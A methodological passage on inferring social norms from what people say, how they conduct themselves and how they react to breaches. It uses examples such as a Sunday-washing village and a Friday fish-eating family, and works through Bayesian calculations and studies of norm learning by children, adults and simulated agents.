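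They explain this by arguing that a belief affects what someone does only if she concludes from it how to act, and she is less likely to do so when the chain of reasoning is long. The beliefs they discuss are mostly factual, such as "vaccines save lives", so the figures don't apply directly to norms. But if they are right, the belief that "it is wrong to eat meat on Fridays" should predict a family's dinners better than the belief that "Friday is a holy day", because the first already mentions the act.

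The correlation between claims and conduct also doesn't measure the size of the gap between them. Suppose every family in the parish claims to keep one more meatless Friday a month than it does. All the claims are false, yet they correlate perfectly with the conduct. In LaPiere's study, nearly every proprietor served the couple and nearly everyone who replied said no, so the gap was large but there was hardly any variation to correlate.

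### The attitudinal fallacy

Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, accuse many fellow sociologists of the *attitudinal fallacy*, the error of inferring how people act in real situations from what they say in interviews and surveys. They think that words and actions both depend on the situation, so there may be no single "real" attitude behind them. They borrow a 1958 example from John Dean and William Whyte, in which a young housewife tells an interviewer that she believes in careful budgeting. Later she goes shopping with a friend she feels competitive with and buys a dress that doesn't fit her budget. Dean and Whyte thought it made no sense to ask which was her real attitude.

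Jerolmack and Khan recommend ethnography, in which the researcher spends time among people and watches what they do. They still consider interviews useful for learning how people see their lives. They also accept inferring what people do from what they say when such statements have proved predictive, as polls have for voting.

One of the studies Jerolmack and Khan criticised was Stephen Vaisey's from 2009, which found that the way American teenagers said they decided between right and wrong predicted the behaviour they reported three years later. They objected that both measures came from the same survey, so the result might show only that people's answers to one questionnaire predict their answers to another. Vaisey replied in *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014), where he called for studying culture with many methods. The meta-analyses partly support each side. An average correlation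 of 0.38 is too high to dismiss surveys as useless, but Kraus also found higher correlations in studies that relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, as Jerolmack and Khan would expect.

Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, consider it too narrow to ask only whether attitudes match behaviour. They also use interviews to learn how people classify one another, what they admire and what they imagine. Watching someone act doesn't by itself reveal why she did it. An interviewer can also plan comparisons, as Lamont did with French and American men of similar education and occupation, while an ethnographer depends more on whom she happens to meet. For conduct that researchers can't observe, such as condom use, asking may be the best method.

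Defenders of interviews also argue that talk is a kind of action, a point Tavory (2020) repeats in *Interviews and Inference*. Jerolmack and Khan accept this, but reply that it doesn't let anyone infer other actions from the talk. They are right, so an investigator who wants to know whether people live by a norm shouldn't rely on interviews alone. But a more accurate record of conduct won't settle the question either, just as the twenty fish dinners didn't.

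Some of Jerolmack and Khan's own examples suggest that a false report can be a useful clue to a norm. Dean found that factory workers exaggerated how often they went to union meetings, and concluded that they had in effect told him how often it was appropriate to go. Their answers are useful for learning what the workers expect of one another, even though they are unreliable as attendance figures. Similarly, 44 percent of the ethicists who did not belong to the American Philosophical Association, their discipline's main society, told Schwitzgebel and Rust that they were paid-up members. They presumably thought that philosophers ought to belong, or at least that other people thought so.

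Jerolmack and Khan also describe a small community in Kansas that Charles Warriner studied in the 1950s. The residents said in public that drinking alcohol was wrong, and the town voted to stay dry, but many of them drank moderately at home. Warriner did not think they were lying. They may have accepted a norm against drinking and broken it in private, or they may have accepted and followed a narrower norm against publicly drinking or defending drinking. To find out which, an investigator would have to see how a resident reacted to finding a bottle in a neighbour's kitchen.

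## Reading norms from regular conduct and from reactions to breaches

Suppose an investigator moves to a village and notices that hardly anyone hangs out washing on a Sunday. The villagers may have a norm against it, or they may wash on Mondays because their mothers did, or spend Sundays visiting relatives. If nobody has ever put the norm into words, asking about it may not help. But she can look for evidence that distinguishes a norm from a habit, first in the pattern itself and then in how people react when someone breaks it.

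### From a pattern to a norm

*Le realtà della norma, le norme come realtà* (Passerini Glazel, 2020) describes a method for examining regular conduct that the Italian legal philosopher Gaetano Carcaterra developed in 2002. The investigator treats the regularity as only a first clue, then checks for seven circumstances, each of which would make a norm a more plausible explanation.

| What it concerns | Circumstance | In the village |
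|---|---|---|
| Prior plausibility | 1. A norm is a fairly plausible explanation from the start. | Many Christian communities have forbidden work on Sundays. |
| Fit | 2. Such a norm would presumably lead most people to behave this way. | Anyone can leave a washing line empty. |
| Fit | 3. People would hardly behave this way without the norm. | The lines stay empty even when Sunday is the first dry day in a week. |
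| Fit | 4. Most people do behave this way. | In 56 of the 60 households, nobody hangs out washing on a Sunday. |
| Hiding | 5. People who deviate avoid notice. | One woman dries her Sunday washing in the attic. |
| Hiding | 6. Without the norm, they would have no reason to avoid notice. | She uses the attic even in bright sunshine. |
| Hiding | 7. Most people who deviate avoid notice. | Three of the four households that wash on Sundays keep it out of sight. |

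The third circumstance best distinguishes a norm from other explanations of the same conduct. A norm requiring umbrellas in the rain would lead people to carry them, but so does the wish to stay dry. In the village, a dry Sunday after a wet week gives everyone a reason to hang out washing, so convenience doesn't explain the empty lines. An investigator should therefore look for occasions when following the supposed norm leaves people worse off in some way.

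The fourth circumstance can lead her to miss norms. On some accounts of acceptance, the swimmers who all condemn urinating in the pool and all do it have a norm against it. But they don't regularly comply with that norm, so she can't infer it from their conduct and would have to notice what they complain about.

The fifth and seventh circumstances are similar but distinct, because shyness could explain one furtive neighbour more easily than it could explain why nearly everyone who deviates is furtive. The sixth is included because people also hide things that no norm forbids. A mushroom picker hides where he goes so that nobody else will pick there, and an employee hides that she is applying for other jobs. The woman with the attic might be embarrassed by her old sheets, but the investigator can rule that out if she hangs the same sheets outside on a Tuesday.

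Conte coined the word *nomotropic* for conduct like this woman's, on the model of "heliotropic", which describes plants that turn towards the sun. People act nomotropically when they act with reference to a norm, whether or not they comply with it. Both the thief who works in secret and a customer who pays because she thinks she ought to are acting nomotropically. In a passage translated by Presi (2023) in *Custom in Action*, Conte called compliance only the "limiting case".

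Drying her sheets in the attic suggests that the woman expects her neighbours to object if they see them. She may think the norm is silly, so hiding the sheets is better evidence of what she believes about her neighbours than of what she accepts herself. She could also be wrong about them. In a case of pluralistic ignorance, every household might be hiding its sheets from the others even though few of them object.

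Investigators also can't use hiding to detect norms that people don't know they follow. Passerini Glazel asks whether anyone can act with reference to a norm without having it in mind. He says he doesn't know, though he notes that a sunflower turns without awareness. Either way, people can't deliberately conceal the breach of a rule they have never noticed. Sacco's French lawyers, for example, don't hide their departures from the unstated rule about delivery. To find such a norm, an investigator needs to make comparisons or watch for reactions.

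### Comparing groups that have stated the rule

Sacco found his rule about delivery by comparing France with Germany. Passerini Glazel divides the method into five steps, which would look like this in the village:

1. In the next valley, a village has a written rule against hanging out washing on Sundays.
2. People there leave their lines empty on Sundays, and the investigator knows that they do so because of the rule.
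3. In her own village, the lines are empty on Sundays too.
4. She finds no such rule in words there.
5. She infers that the same norm may operate there unspoken.

Passerini Glazel compares this to a geography exercise in which pupils lay a transparent map with place names over a blank one. Contrasts between countries can also help. Sacco observed that courts in different countries reach different results under identical statutes, and the same results under different ones. He concluded that in at least some of these countries an unstated rule comes between the law that lawyers teach and the law that courts apply.

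The second step is the hardest, because the investigator has to know that the written rule causes the empty washing lines in the next valley. People there may ignore the rule and spend their Sundays with relatives, like everyone else in the region. The fifth step can mislead even if the second is sound. The neighbours' rule covers only washing lines, but her own villagers might object to any visible work on a Sunday, including mowing the lawn, so the written rule is best used to suggest what to look for next. There may also be no comparable group nearby, and no group has put all its norms into words.

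### What people do after a breach

If one of the four households hangs its sheets in full view, the investigator can see how the neighbours react. Passerini Glazel calls a reaction *nomotrophic*, from the Greek word for "nourish", if it is meant to keep a norm alive after somebody has broken it or when somebody might. The main example in *Disused Norms* (Passerini Glazel, 2011) comes from Theodor Geiger. Every family has regular ways of doing things that come neither from the law nor from anyone's instructions. The norms behind them may not be apparent until a member departs from the usual way, or is about to. He then feels a pang of conscience, and if he goes ahead the others disapprove.

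Reactions to a breach can be much milder than a sanction. Passerini Glazel quotes the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who imagined waiting in a café for a friend who doesn't come. He could ask the waiter about his friend in an irritated tone, reproach the friend later, or accept an apology. He could also stay at the table for hours to show how much the appointment mattered, or tell everyone and enjoy the scandal. People can also react before a breach, as when a neighbour says on Saturday, "You won't be putting those out tomorrow, will you?" An investigator who counts only punishments will miss most of these reactions.

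Luhmann distinguished expectations that people give up when events disappoint them from expectations that they hold on to. Someone whose friend fails to turn up corrects a prediction if he concludes that the friend is unreliable, but holds the friend to a norm if he insists that the friend should have come. In a village where the washing lines are normally empty on Sundays, neighbours who see sheets hanging out may be surprised, decide that some people wash on Sundays, and think no more of it. That would suggest they had only a habit. If they go on thinking that the sheets should not be there, they are treating the empty lines as a standard.

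#### Punishing, forgiving and complying

Suppose the household with the sheets apologises. One neighbour refuses to speak to them anyway, and another forgives them. Passerini Glazel, following the linguist Maria-Elisabeth Conte, argues that people who punish and people who forgive take the same three things for granted:

1. The act took place.
2. It was wrong by some norm.
3. The person they punish or forgive is responsible for it.

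Someone who rejected the second assumption would say, "There is nothing to forgive." "I forgive you" is therefore as good a clue to a norm as punishment is. It is a better clue than "Never mind", which could mean that the speaker overlooks the breach or that she sees none. Passerini Glazel also describes a Canadian pardon that offenders can receive only after serving their whole sentence. It cancels the conviction's remaining legal consequences but doesn't imply that the offence was permitted.

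The third assumption needs care because in some cultures a person can be responsible for what somebody else did. If the neighbours shun a landlady, her lodger may be the one who hung out the sheets.

People who merely comply need not assume any of this. A woman can leave her washing line empty without thinking about laundry at all. Sacco held that someone who silently follows a custom is carrying out a plan, while someone who speaks or writes wants to make something known. The legal scholar Emilio Betti disagreed, holding that every practical activity implicitly expresses a view. He seems right about some conduct, such as when a mourner makes a show of removing his hat and stares at the man who hasn't. But it is often hard to tell what the view is. Workers who "work to rule", for example, follow every regulation to the letter in order to get rid of one of them.

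A reaction is evidence only about the person who reacts, so the investigator should also watch how others respond. If the household apologises and other neighbours join in the criticism, the norm is probably common in the village. If people tell the critic to mind her own business, she may be the only one who still accepts the norm about Sundays.

### How readily people infer norms

Newcomers and children, like investigators, infer norms from conduct, sometimes from very little of it. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested this with three-year-olds in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*. Each child watched an adult take some odd objects out of a bag, laugh at them, and do something pointless, such as pushing one forward with a piece of wood. A puppet then got much the same result in a different way. Nobody told the child there was a right way to do it.

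For some children, the adult performed the action as a demonstration. Others happened to see a stranger do it at another table, either on purpose or by accident with an "Oops!" Each child went through this four times with different objects. In a second experiment, the objects were junk from a rubbish bag, so that they would not seem to have a proper use. Each experiment involved 48 children. The researchers counted how many times out of four a child protested at what the puppet did, with these averages:

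| Objects | Adult demonstrates | Stranger acts on purpose | Stranger acts by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the adult's own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Junk from a rubbish bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The children protested more when the adult had acted on purpose, so they were not just correcting a clumsy puppet. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that children of this age readily invent norms and enforce them. That may overstate what most of the children did. Even after a demonstration, they protested on fewer than half the occasions, although the researchers suggest some were shy. The count of protests also included remarks like "Not like this!" and silent demonstrations of the adult's way, which a child might offer without thinking the puppet had broken a rule.

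Still, some children apparently defended a norm that nobody else had. The adult had seemed to make up the action on the spot. An observer who heard only the protests might have concluded that the adults had a rule about pushing objects with pieces of wood.

Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, regard spontaneous enforcement as very good evidence that a child understands norms. They consider other measures weaker. A toddler who moves a pawn forward one square, for example, may know nothing about chess. Measuring how long babies look at an unexpected action can't distinguish a baby who thought something *would* happen from one who thought it *should*. A child who doesn't intervene may be shy, may not care or may not understand the norm. These measures concern what the child understands, which is a separate question from whether her community accepts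 the norm she enforces.

Adults also take what is common as a sign of what others approve of. For *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (2024), Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues ran six online studies with 2,671 participants. They asked participants for their views of various behaviours, told them that either 20 or 80 percent of people behaved that way, and asked again. After hearing 80 percent, participants thought others approved of the behaviour more and rated it as more moral. After hearing 20 percent, they lowered both judgments, but by a smaller amount.

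The participants changed their beliefs about what others consider moral more than their beliefs about what is moral for themselves. Their views also changed more on fairness and conventions than on harm or personal preferences. This roughly fits Bicchieri's distinction between social norms and moral convictions. The studies used short descriptions and recorded what people said they would do, so they don't show how anyone would act.

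Inferring approval from frequency is often reasonable, because people tend to avoid doing openly what their neighbours condemn. But when a villager tells the investigator that the neighbours disapprove of Sunday washing, he may have inferred this from the empty washing lines, just as she did. His answer then adds little to her own observations. She should ask how he knows, and whether he has ever heard anyone complain.

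### Reactions that mislead

People sometimes enforce norms that they privately reject. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy had participants taste wine in one experiment and judge an academic text in another. In both, participants learned that other members of their group had given ratings that conflicted with what an unprejudiced person would probably think. Many went along with the group. Participants could then evaluate someone who had disagreed with it. Those who had conformed under pressure criticised this person when the group would see their evaluation, but were kinder in private.

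Willer and his colleagues explain that people who conform under pressure worry about looking insincere, and criticising someone else makes them look like true believers. A third experiment supported this explanation, because observers took enforcement as a sign of sincere support. An investigator could easily make the same mistake. To detect false enforcement, she can compare what a critic says in front of others with what the critic says or does when nobody else will know. Criticism that disappears in private is poor evidence of what the critic thinks is right, though it may still be good evidence of a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

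People also punish others who have broken no norm that the investigator would recognise. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had people in sixteen cities play the same game for money. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a joint project, which paid all four members 0.4 tokens each for every token put in. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens on each token she put in, while the group gained 0.6. The members ended with 20 tokens each if they all kept everything and 32 each if they all contributed everything.

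After each round, players could see what the others had contributed and could pay one token to take three away from another player. In every city some people punished players who had contributed less than they had, which looks like enforcement of a norm of cooperation. But people also punished players who had contributed at least as much as they had. This was rare in cities such as Boston and Melbourne, but in Athens and Muscat it was about as severe as the punishment of people who contributed less.

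Herrmann and his colleagues thought that revenge was a likely motive when players in Athens punished generous contributors. Someone who had lost tokens for contributing little might suspect the generous players of having punished him and strike back. People in Athens may also accept a norm against contributing too much, since people sometimes resent a colleague who makes them look lazy. An investigator would conclude that they do if she assumed that every punishment enforces a norm. The players were anonymous and could not talk, so they gave no explanation for their punishments.

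Outside a laboratory, an investigator can look for signs that distinguish revenge from norm enforcement. An avenger cares about who wronged him, so he will probably spare a stranger who contributed the same amount as the offender. People enforcing a norm are more likely to punish such strangers too, to say what the offender did wrong, and to stop if he changes his conduct. These signs are not conclusive, because revenge can follow a norm, as in a feud.

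### When nobody reacts

On the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, a rule required people to marry outside their own clan and forbade affairs within it. When the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski asked about the rule, the islanders expressed horror at the idea of breaking it and said that breaches caused disease. Yet he found that affairs within the clan were not unusual, and that people had magic to ward off the consequences (*Crime and Custom in Savage Society*, 1926).

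A young man called Kima'i had an affair with his mother's sister's daughter. People knew and disapproved, but did nothing. Then a rival who wanted to marry the girl accused Kima'i of incest in front of the whole village. The next morning Kima'i put on festive dress, climbed a palm tree, publicly accused his rival, and jumped to his death. In the fighting that followed, somebody wounded the rival.

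An observer who had left the island a week earlier would have recorded a breach that everyone knew about and nobody punished. She might have concluded that the rule existed only in what people said, though the gossip and the couple's secrecy would have suggested otherwise. Probably few people learned anything new from the accusation, but after it no one could pretend not to know.

The islanders may have accepted the norm against affairs within the clan but enforced it only when a breach became public, or they may have cared mainly about a narrower norm against conducting such affairs openly. Their disapproval of Kima'i before the accusation favours the first reading, while the remedial magic and general tolerance favour the second. The same question arises about Warriner's Kansas drinkers, but in the Trobriand case there was at least a public scandal to observe.

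Silence after a breach has several other possible causes. People may be afraid of the offender. They may also think they lack the *standing* to object, meaning that it is not their place. A lodger who sees the father of the Friday family eating pork may disapprove but think only the grandmother has standing to object. The norm may also be falling out of use.

| Why nobody objects | Signs to look for |
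|---|---|
| Fear | People complain in private, or object once the offender has lost his power over them. |
| Lack of standing | People say that it is not for them to object, and expect somebody else to do so. |
| A norm falling out of use | Even people with standing and nothing to fear let breaches pass, but older people remember objections. |
| No norm | Nobody objects, even in private, and nobody remembers anyone objecting. |

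Norms of dress and etiquette often fall out of use without anyone abolishing them. Passerini Glazel cites the philosopher John Searle, who observed that institutions such as money and marriage grow stronger with use, while shirts and shoes wear out.

Kelsen accepted that disuse can end even a legal norm. As Passerini Glazel recounts, he compared a legal norm to a man, who has to be born and then has to eat to stay alive. Likewise, somebody has to make a legal norm, and it then has to have some effect in practice to remain in force.

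Norms usually fade gradually. In the village, the oldest residents may remember the minister visiting anyone who hung out washing on a Sunday. Their children might only mildly disapprove, and their grandchildren might not notice. An investigator who observed the village for a single season would find a mixture of these attitudes. She would learn more by comparing age groups, or by returning a few years later to see whether the woman with the attic has started drying her washing in the garden. If people who break a norm no longer hide it, they probably no longer expect anyone to object.

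An objection after years of silence is hard to interpret. If the minister complains about the sheets, he may be voicing what many villagers still think, or trying to revive a norm that the rest have given up. The investigator should see whether anyone responds by taking in the washing, which would help distinguish the two cases.

### A checklist

1. Record who follows the pattern, on which occasions, and how many people don't. List the explanations that would work without a norm.
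2. Look for occasions when those explanations predict different conduct, such as the first dry Sunday after a wet week.
3. Find the people who deviate. Note whether they hide, and whether they would have a reason to hide without the norm.
4. Look for a similar group that has put the rule into words. Use its wording to suggest further cases to observe.
5. Keep a record of breaches that draw no reaction as well as those that do. People remember scandals and forget quiet Sundays.
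6. For each reaction, ask whether the person is holding the offender to a standard or is merely surprised, vengeful or in a bad temper. Count apologies, excuses and forgiveness as well as punishments.
7. Watch how the offender and the bystanders respond to the criticism.
8. Compare what critics do in public with what they do in private.
9. If nobody reacts, find out who would have had the standing to object, what they would have risked, and what they say when the offender is not there.
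10. State whose norm it appears to be and exactly what it forbids. "Most households over fifty object to visible washing on Sundays" may be all that the evidence supports, even if "the village keeps the Sabbath" sounds better.

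## Weighing the clues together, with a worked calculation

An investigator who has watched a family's dinners, heard one rebuke and asked one question may find that her evidence points in different directions. *Bayes' rule* tells her how far each piece should change her mind, provided she can say how probable it was under each explanation. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divided by the probability of the evidence overall. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and a bar for "given":

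P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Statisticians call P(H) the *prior*, P(E | H) the *likelihood* and P(H | E) the *posterior*. To get P(E), she multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis on her list and adds the results.

### The Friday family in numbers

In this version of the example, the Friday family has never mentioned a rule. The investigator considers three explanations for the fish: the family accepts an unspoken norm against meat on Fridays, it eats fish out of habit, or it buys fish because Friday is market day. She gives them priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. All the figures for this family are invented.

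She sees fish at dinner on all twenty Fridays. All three explanations predict this equally well, so their probabilities do not change, and two hundred more such dinners would not change them either.

Then the father serves pork and the grandmother scolds him. The investigator puts the probability of such a rebuke at 0.5 if the family accepts a norm, since people often let a breach pass, and at 0.02 if it doesn't, since grandmothers sometimes scold for other reasons.

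Norm: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

Habit: 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01

Market day: 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006

The total is 0.116, so the probability of the norm is now 0.1 ÷ 0.116, or about 0.86.

Over coffee she asks whether the family has a rule about Fridays, and everyone says no. She would expect this answer with probability 0.9 from a family without a norm and 0.4 from a family with an unspoken one, because people who have never put a norm into words may not recognise it when a guest states it. Multiplying again gives 0.04 for the norm, 0.009 for habit and 0.0054 for market day, so the probability of the norm falls to about 0.74.

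| Explanation | At the start | After twenty fish dinners | After the rebuke | After the denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Habit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Market day | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The denial is much too weak as evidence to cancel the rebuke. The rebuke was 25 times as probable with a norm as without one (0.5 ÷ 0.02), while the denial was only 2.25 times as probable without a norm as with one (0.9 ÷ 0.4). The order makes no difference. If she had asked first, the probability of a norm would have dropped to 0.10 and then risen to the same 0.74.

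This assumes that, whichever explanation is true, the rebuke doesn't affect how the family answers. But after an ugly scene over the pork, a real family might deny having a rule just to keep the peace, which would make the denial even weaker evidence.

### Changing the assumptions

Since the figures are guesses, the investigator should see what happens when she changes them one at a time.

| Change | Final probability of the norm |
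|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| The norm's prior is 0.05 | 0.37 |
| The norm's prior is 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Without a norm, a rebuke has probability 0.1 | 0.36 |
| With a norm, a denial has probability 0.05 | 0.26 |
| On market day, there is a 1 in 20 chance of no fish | 0.79 |

The result depends heavily on how often the grandmother would scold if there were no norm. The investigator can check this by observing how often she finds fault with the father's cooking on other days. The 0.05 for a denial would suit a family that talks freely about its rules, where people would be unlikely to forget one when asked.

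The last change makes the fish dinners informative after all. If the market-day explanation is right and the market has a 1 in 20 chance of running out of fish each Friday, the probability of twenty fish dinners in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A long record of conduct is therefore useful if the explanations predict even slightly different behavior.

### Counting the same witness twice

A month later the father serves sausages on a Friday and the grandmother scolds him again. This second rebuke is weaker evidence of a norm than the first, because any other cause of the first, such as the grandmother's low opinion of the father's cooking, would probably produce the second too. Suppose that, once the grandmother has scolded him, the probability that she does so again is 0.8 with a norm and 0.6 without. The second rebuke is then only 1.33 times as probable with the norm as without it, and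 the probability of the norm rises from 0.74 to 0.79. If the investigator had treated the second rebuke as a clue of the same strength as the first, the probability would have risen to 0.99.

A rebuke from an uncle who has never heard the grandmother complain would be much stronger evidence, perhaps nearly as strong as her first rebuke. It would be much weaker if he were only repeating what she said at lunch.

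Something similar holds for opinions in Lin's model of honest answers. The more people have formed an opinion separately, the more weight an observer should give their average when she estimates what her own group thinks. If private impressions are as uncertain as the shared prior, the average view of two strangers gets a weight of one half, and that of ten strangers gets five sixths. These weights assume that the strangers formed their impressions separately. If ten parishioners all remember the same sermon, the evidence they provide is closer to that of one separate witness than of ten.

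### A norm that everyone enforces and nobody accepts

The investigator's list leaves out false enforcement, which the wine-tasting experiments produced in the laboratory. Suppose she adds the hypothesis that the whole family enforces the norm though nobody privately accepts it, gives it a prior of 0.05, and lowers the prior for habit to 0.45.

If she thinks that false enforcers scold as readily as sincere ones, a rebuke multiplies the weights of both hypotheses by 0.5. The sincere norm therefore remains four times as probable as false enforcement, however many rebukes she observes. Even if every relative scolds the father, the probability of the sincere norm can't rise above 0.8.

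Private questions can help separate a sincere norm from false enforcement. If the denial over coffee was equally likely under both, the sincere norm now has a probability of 0.63, false enforcement 0.16, and habit and market day together 0.21. The investigator then asks the father and the grandmother, separately and in private, whether they themselves think it wrong to serve meat on a Friday. Both say no. If each "no" has a probability of 0.2 under a sincere norm and 0.9 otherwise, the probability of a sincere norm drops to 0.08, while false enforcement rises to 0.39 and habit and market day together rise to 0.53.

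She then asks each of them whether *the others* think it wrong, and both say yes. If each "yes" has a probability of 0.9 where people enforce the norm, whether sincerely or not, and 0.1 where they don't, the probability of false enforcement rises to 0.82. The calculation assumes that people answer candidly, but the grandmother may want to look modern in front of a visitor.

### What many people share and what one person wants

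One diner who carries her tray back to the counter may just like tidiness. If ten strangers all do it, a norm is a better explanation, because otherwise each would need a private reason. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) presents a formal model built on this idea, in which a norm applies to everyone in a situation, while desires differ from person to person.

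Suppose a diner returns her tray with probability 0.8 if there is a norm of doing so and 0.3 if there isn't. One returned tray is then 2.7 times as probable with the norm as without it, and ten returned trays are about 18,000 times as probable. The second figure is right only if nothing else affects all ten diners. A tray rack beside the exit would make them all more likely to return their trays, so an investigator who considers only norms and desires as explanations will infer norms too often.

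Tan and Ong tested the model on 200 Americans, using one story about trays and another about litter. Some participants estimated how likely people were to act a certain way, given what those people wanted and whether a norm existed. The researchers put these estimates into Bayes' rule and compared the results with other participants' judgments of how likely the norm was after seeing what people did. In the tray story, participants thought the norm less likely when a diner left the tray on the table, and more likely again when an onlooker asked the diner to return it.

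Tan and Ong compared three versions of the model. In the first, norms influence conduct both directly and by changing what people want. In the second, they do so only directly, and in the third, only by changing what people want. Averaged over the two stories, the versions correlated with people's judgments at 0.94, 0.93 and 0.91. Tan and Ong favour the first version. The litter story supports that choice, but the tray story doesn't, because a version without norms did just as well there (0.94). Many participants were also sure of the norms before they saw anyone act, so the evidence could do little to change their minds.

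Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* by inventing norms about how cartoon characters move. In each of three experiments, 32 participants began by estimating the probability that the norm existed at close to 0.5. In the third experiment, their average estimate was 0.32 when a quarter of the characters conformed, 0.57 when half did, 0.75 when three quarters did and 0.85 when all did. A Bayesian model predicted such judgments better than a running tally of conformers did.

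Unlike Tan and Ong, Duan and colleagues got the best predictions from a model in which people infer norms and desires separately, though its lead was small. The difference may come from the materials. People have obvious reasons to want to drop litter or leave a tray, but it is hard to imagine why a cartoon character would want to move in a straight line. Neither study shows that people's inferences are correct. Duan's participants became fairly confident of a norm without seeing anyone object to anything, even though a shared habit would explain the evidence equally well.

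### What a rebuke reveals about the person who gives it

The calculation for the Friday family used one fixed figure for how likely a rebuke is when there is no norm. However, in *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) show that observers revise their opinions of the act and the punisher together.

The model uses *inverse planning*: it works backwards from a choice to the beliefs and motives that would have led a planner to make it. Observers assume that an authority weighs the harm to the target (which she may welcome or regret), how well the punishment fits the wrong, and what she herself gains or loses. A harsh punishment can therefore mean that the act was very wrong, that the authority dislikes the target, or that she gains from it.

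The researchers invented societies with unfamiliar acts such as "daxing", so that participants would have no prior opinions about them. In a study of 358 people, the model predicted how much participants would change their minds about how wrong an act was. Its predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.93 in scenarios that the researchers had not used to fit it. People learned more from a punishment by the target's ally than from one by a competitor. By the same reasoning, the grandmother's scolding is better evidence of a norm if she dotes on the father than if she has never liked him.

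In a final study, participants saw the same authority harshly punish four people for daxing. Those told beforehand that the authority was just came to agree with those told that daxing was wrong. But on a seven-point scale, those told that daxing was harmless ended up about two points away from those told it was wrong, and these two groups now disagreed about the authority as well. In this model, people can reason properly from the same punishments and still disagree about the norm. An investigator's starting opinions can affect her conclusions in the same way, so she should state them.

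### Learning norms that do not exist

Researchers need a community whose norms they know to test whether Bayesian inference identifies norms correctly. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulated one in which agents gather apples beside a river that slowly fills with dirt. Three experienced agents follow five norms. For example, nobody may take apples from another's territory, cleaners must clean the river once it is more than 30 percent dirty, and farmers must pay the cleaners in apples. A newcomer program observes them for 300 steps and calculates a probability for each of 68 possible norms. Oldenburg and Tan counted a norm as learned once its probability reached 0.95.

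They scored the newcomer with two measures:

recall = real norms learned ÷ all real norms

precision = real norms learned ÷ all norms learned

Average recall was 0.83 at the end, so the newcomer typically learned about four of the five norms that the experienced agents followed. Average precision was only 0.32, so it had learned roughly thirteen norms in all, about nine of them spurious. A quarter of the way through, recall had been 0.25 and precision 0.47. Longer observation therefore added more spurious norms than real ones.

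One cause of this over-learning was that circumstances unrelated to any norm kept some conduct from ever occurring. The newcomer inferred that moving about was forbidden when the river was more than 55 percent dirty. No such rule existed, but the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty, so nobody ever moved about in those conditions. Oldenburg and Tan call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Likewise, a guest who never sees the Friday family eat venison could conclude that they forbid it, when the local butcher has never stocked it.

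The other cause was that the program judged each norm as if it were the only one, because comparing every possible combination of the 68 norms would take far too long. This prevents *explaining away*, in which one hypothesis loses support because another already accounts for the evidence. When a cleaner starts work on a river that is 45 percent dirty, the rule to clean it above 30 percent and the rule to clean it above 40 percent both gain support. Some of these errors are harmless, since anyone who follows the 30 percent rule also follows the 40 percent rule. The newcomer would therefore behave somewhat better than the low precision suggests.

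The program also missed a real norm, the farmers' obligation to pay the cleaners. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the program counted the missed payments as evidence against the obligation and gave it an average probability of only 0.4.

The simulation had no sanctions, and adding them would help with only some of these mistakes. A farmer who scolds himself or gets scolded for not paying would reveal the obligation. But nobody can react to a breach that never happens, so reactions wouldn't show that the rule about the very dirty river is imaginary. An investigator who suspects that an apparent prohibition is accidental has to ask about it or give people a chance to break it, for example by offering them venison.

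Over-learning can even create the norms that learners wrongly infer. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no norms to learn. Each tried out norms it had tentatively inferred from the others, and they converged on a shared set, many of them pointless. The researchers had built the learners to want to comply with whatever norms they inferred, so the result may apply less to people who like to test a rule before obeying it.

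Language models make related mistakes. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found that models new to a group copied its members' unenforced quirks along with its real norm. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that kept a false rule through 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it.

### What the investigator has to supply

To use Bayes' rule, the investigator has to find her own hypotheses and likelihoods. Tan and Ong got their likelihoods by asking people. Oldenburg and Tan could calculate theirs, because they had designed the agents and knew what each one wanted. Someone studying a real family has to rely on experience of similar families, and must be careful about what counts as similar. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants read sixteen stories about two people who might share food. They inferred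 different things from the same act, about what someone wanted and how much trouble it had been, depending on how close the two people were. A figure for how readily strangers rebuke one another may therefore be useless for a grandmother and her son.

Each hypothesis may also need to specify who accepts the norm and since when. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews methods for detecting both norms that drift over time and sub-communities with their own norms. Adding these details makes the list of hypotheses longer and the likelihoods harder to estimate.

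*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) offers an account of learning from sanctions that needs no such list. Suppose someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The friend can draw on that remark later, which makes her less likely to act that way in a similar position or to tolerate it in others, even though the remark didn't punish the prime minister. This may well be closer to how people learn most norms, but it doesn't give an investigator the probability she wants that the norm exists, or a way to see which assumption that probability depends on.

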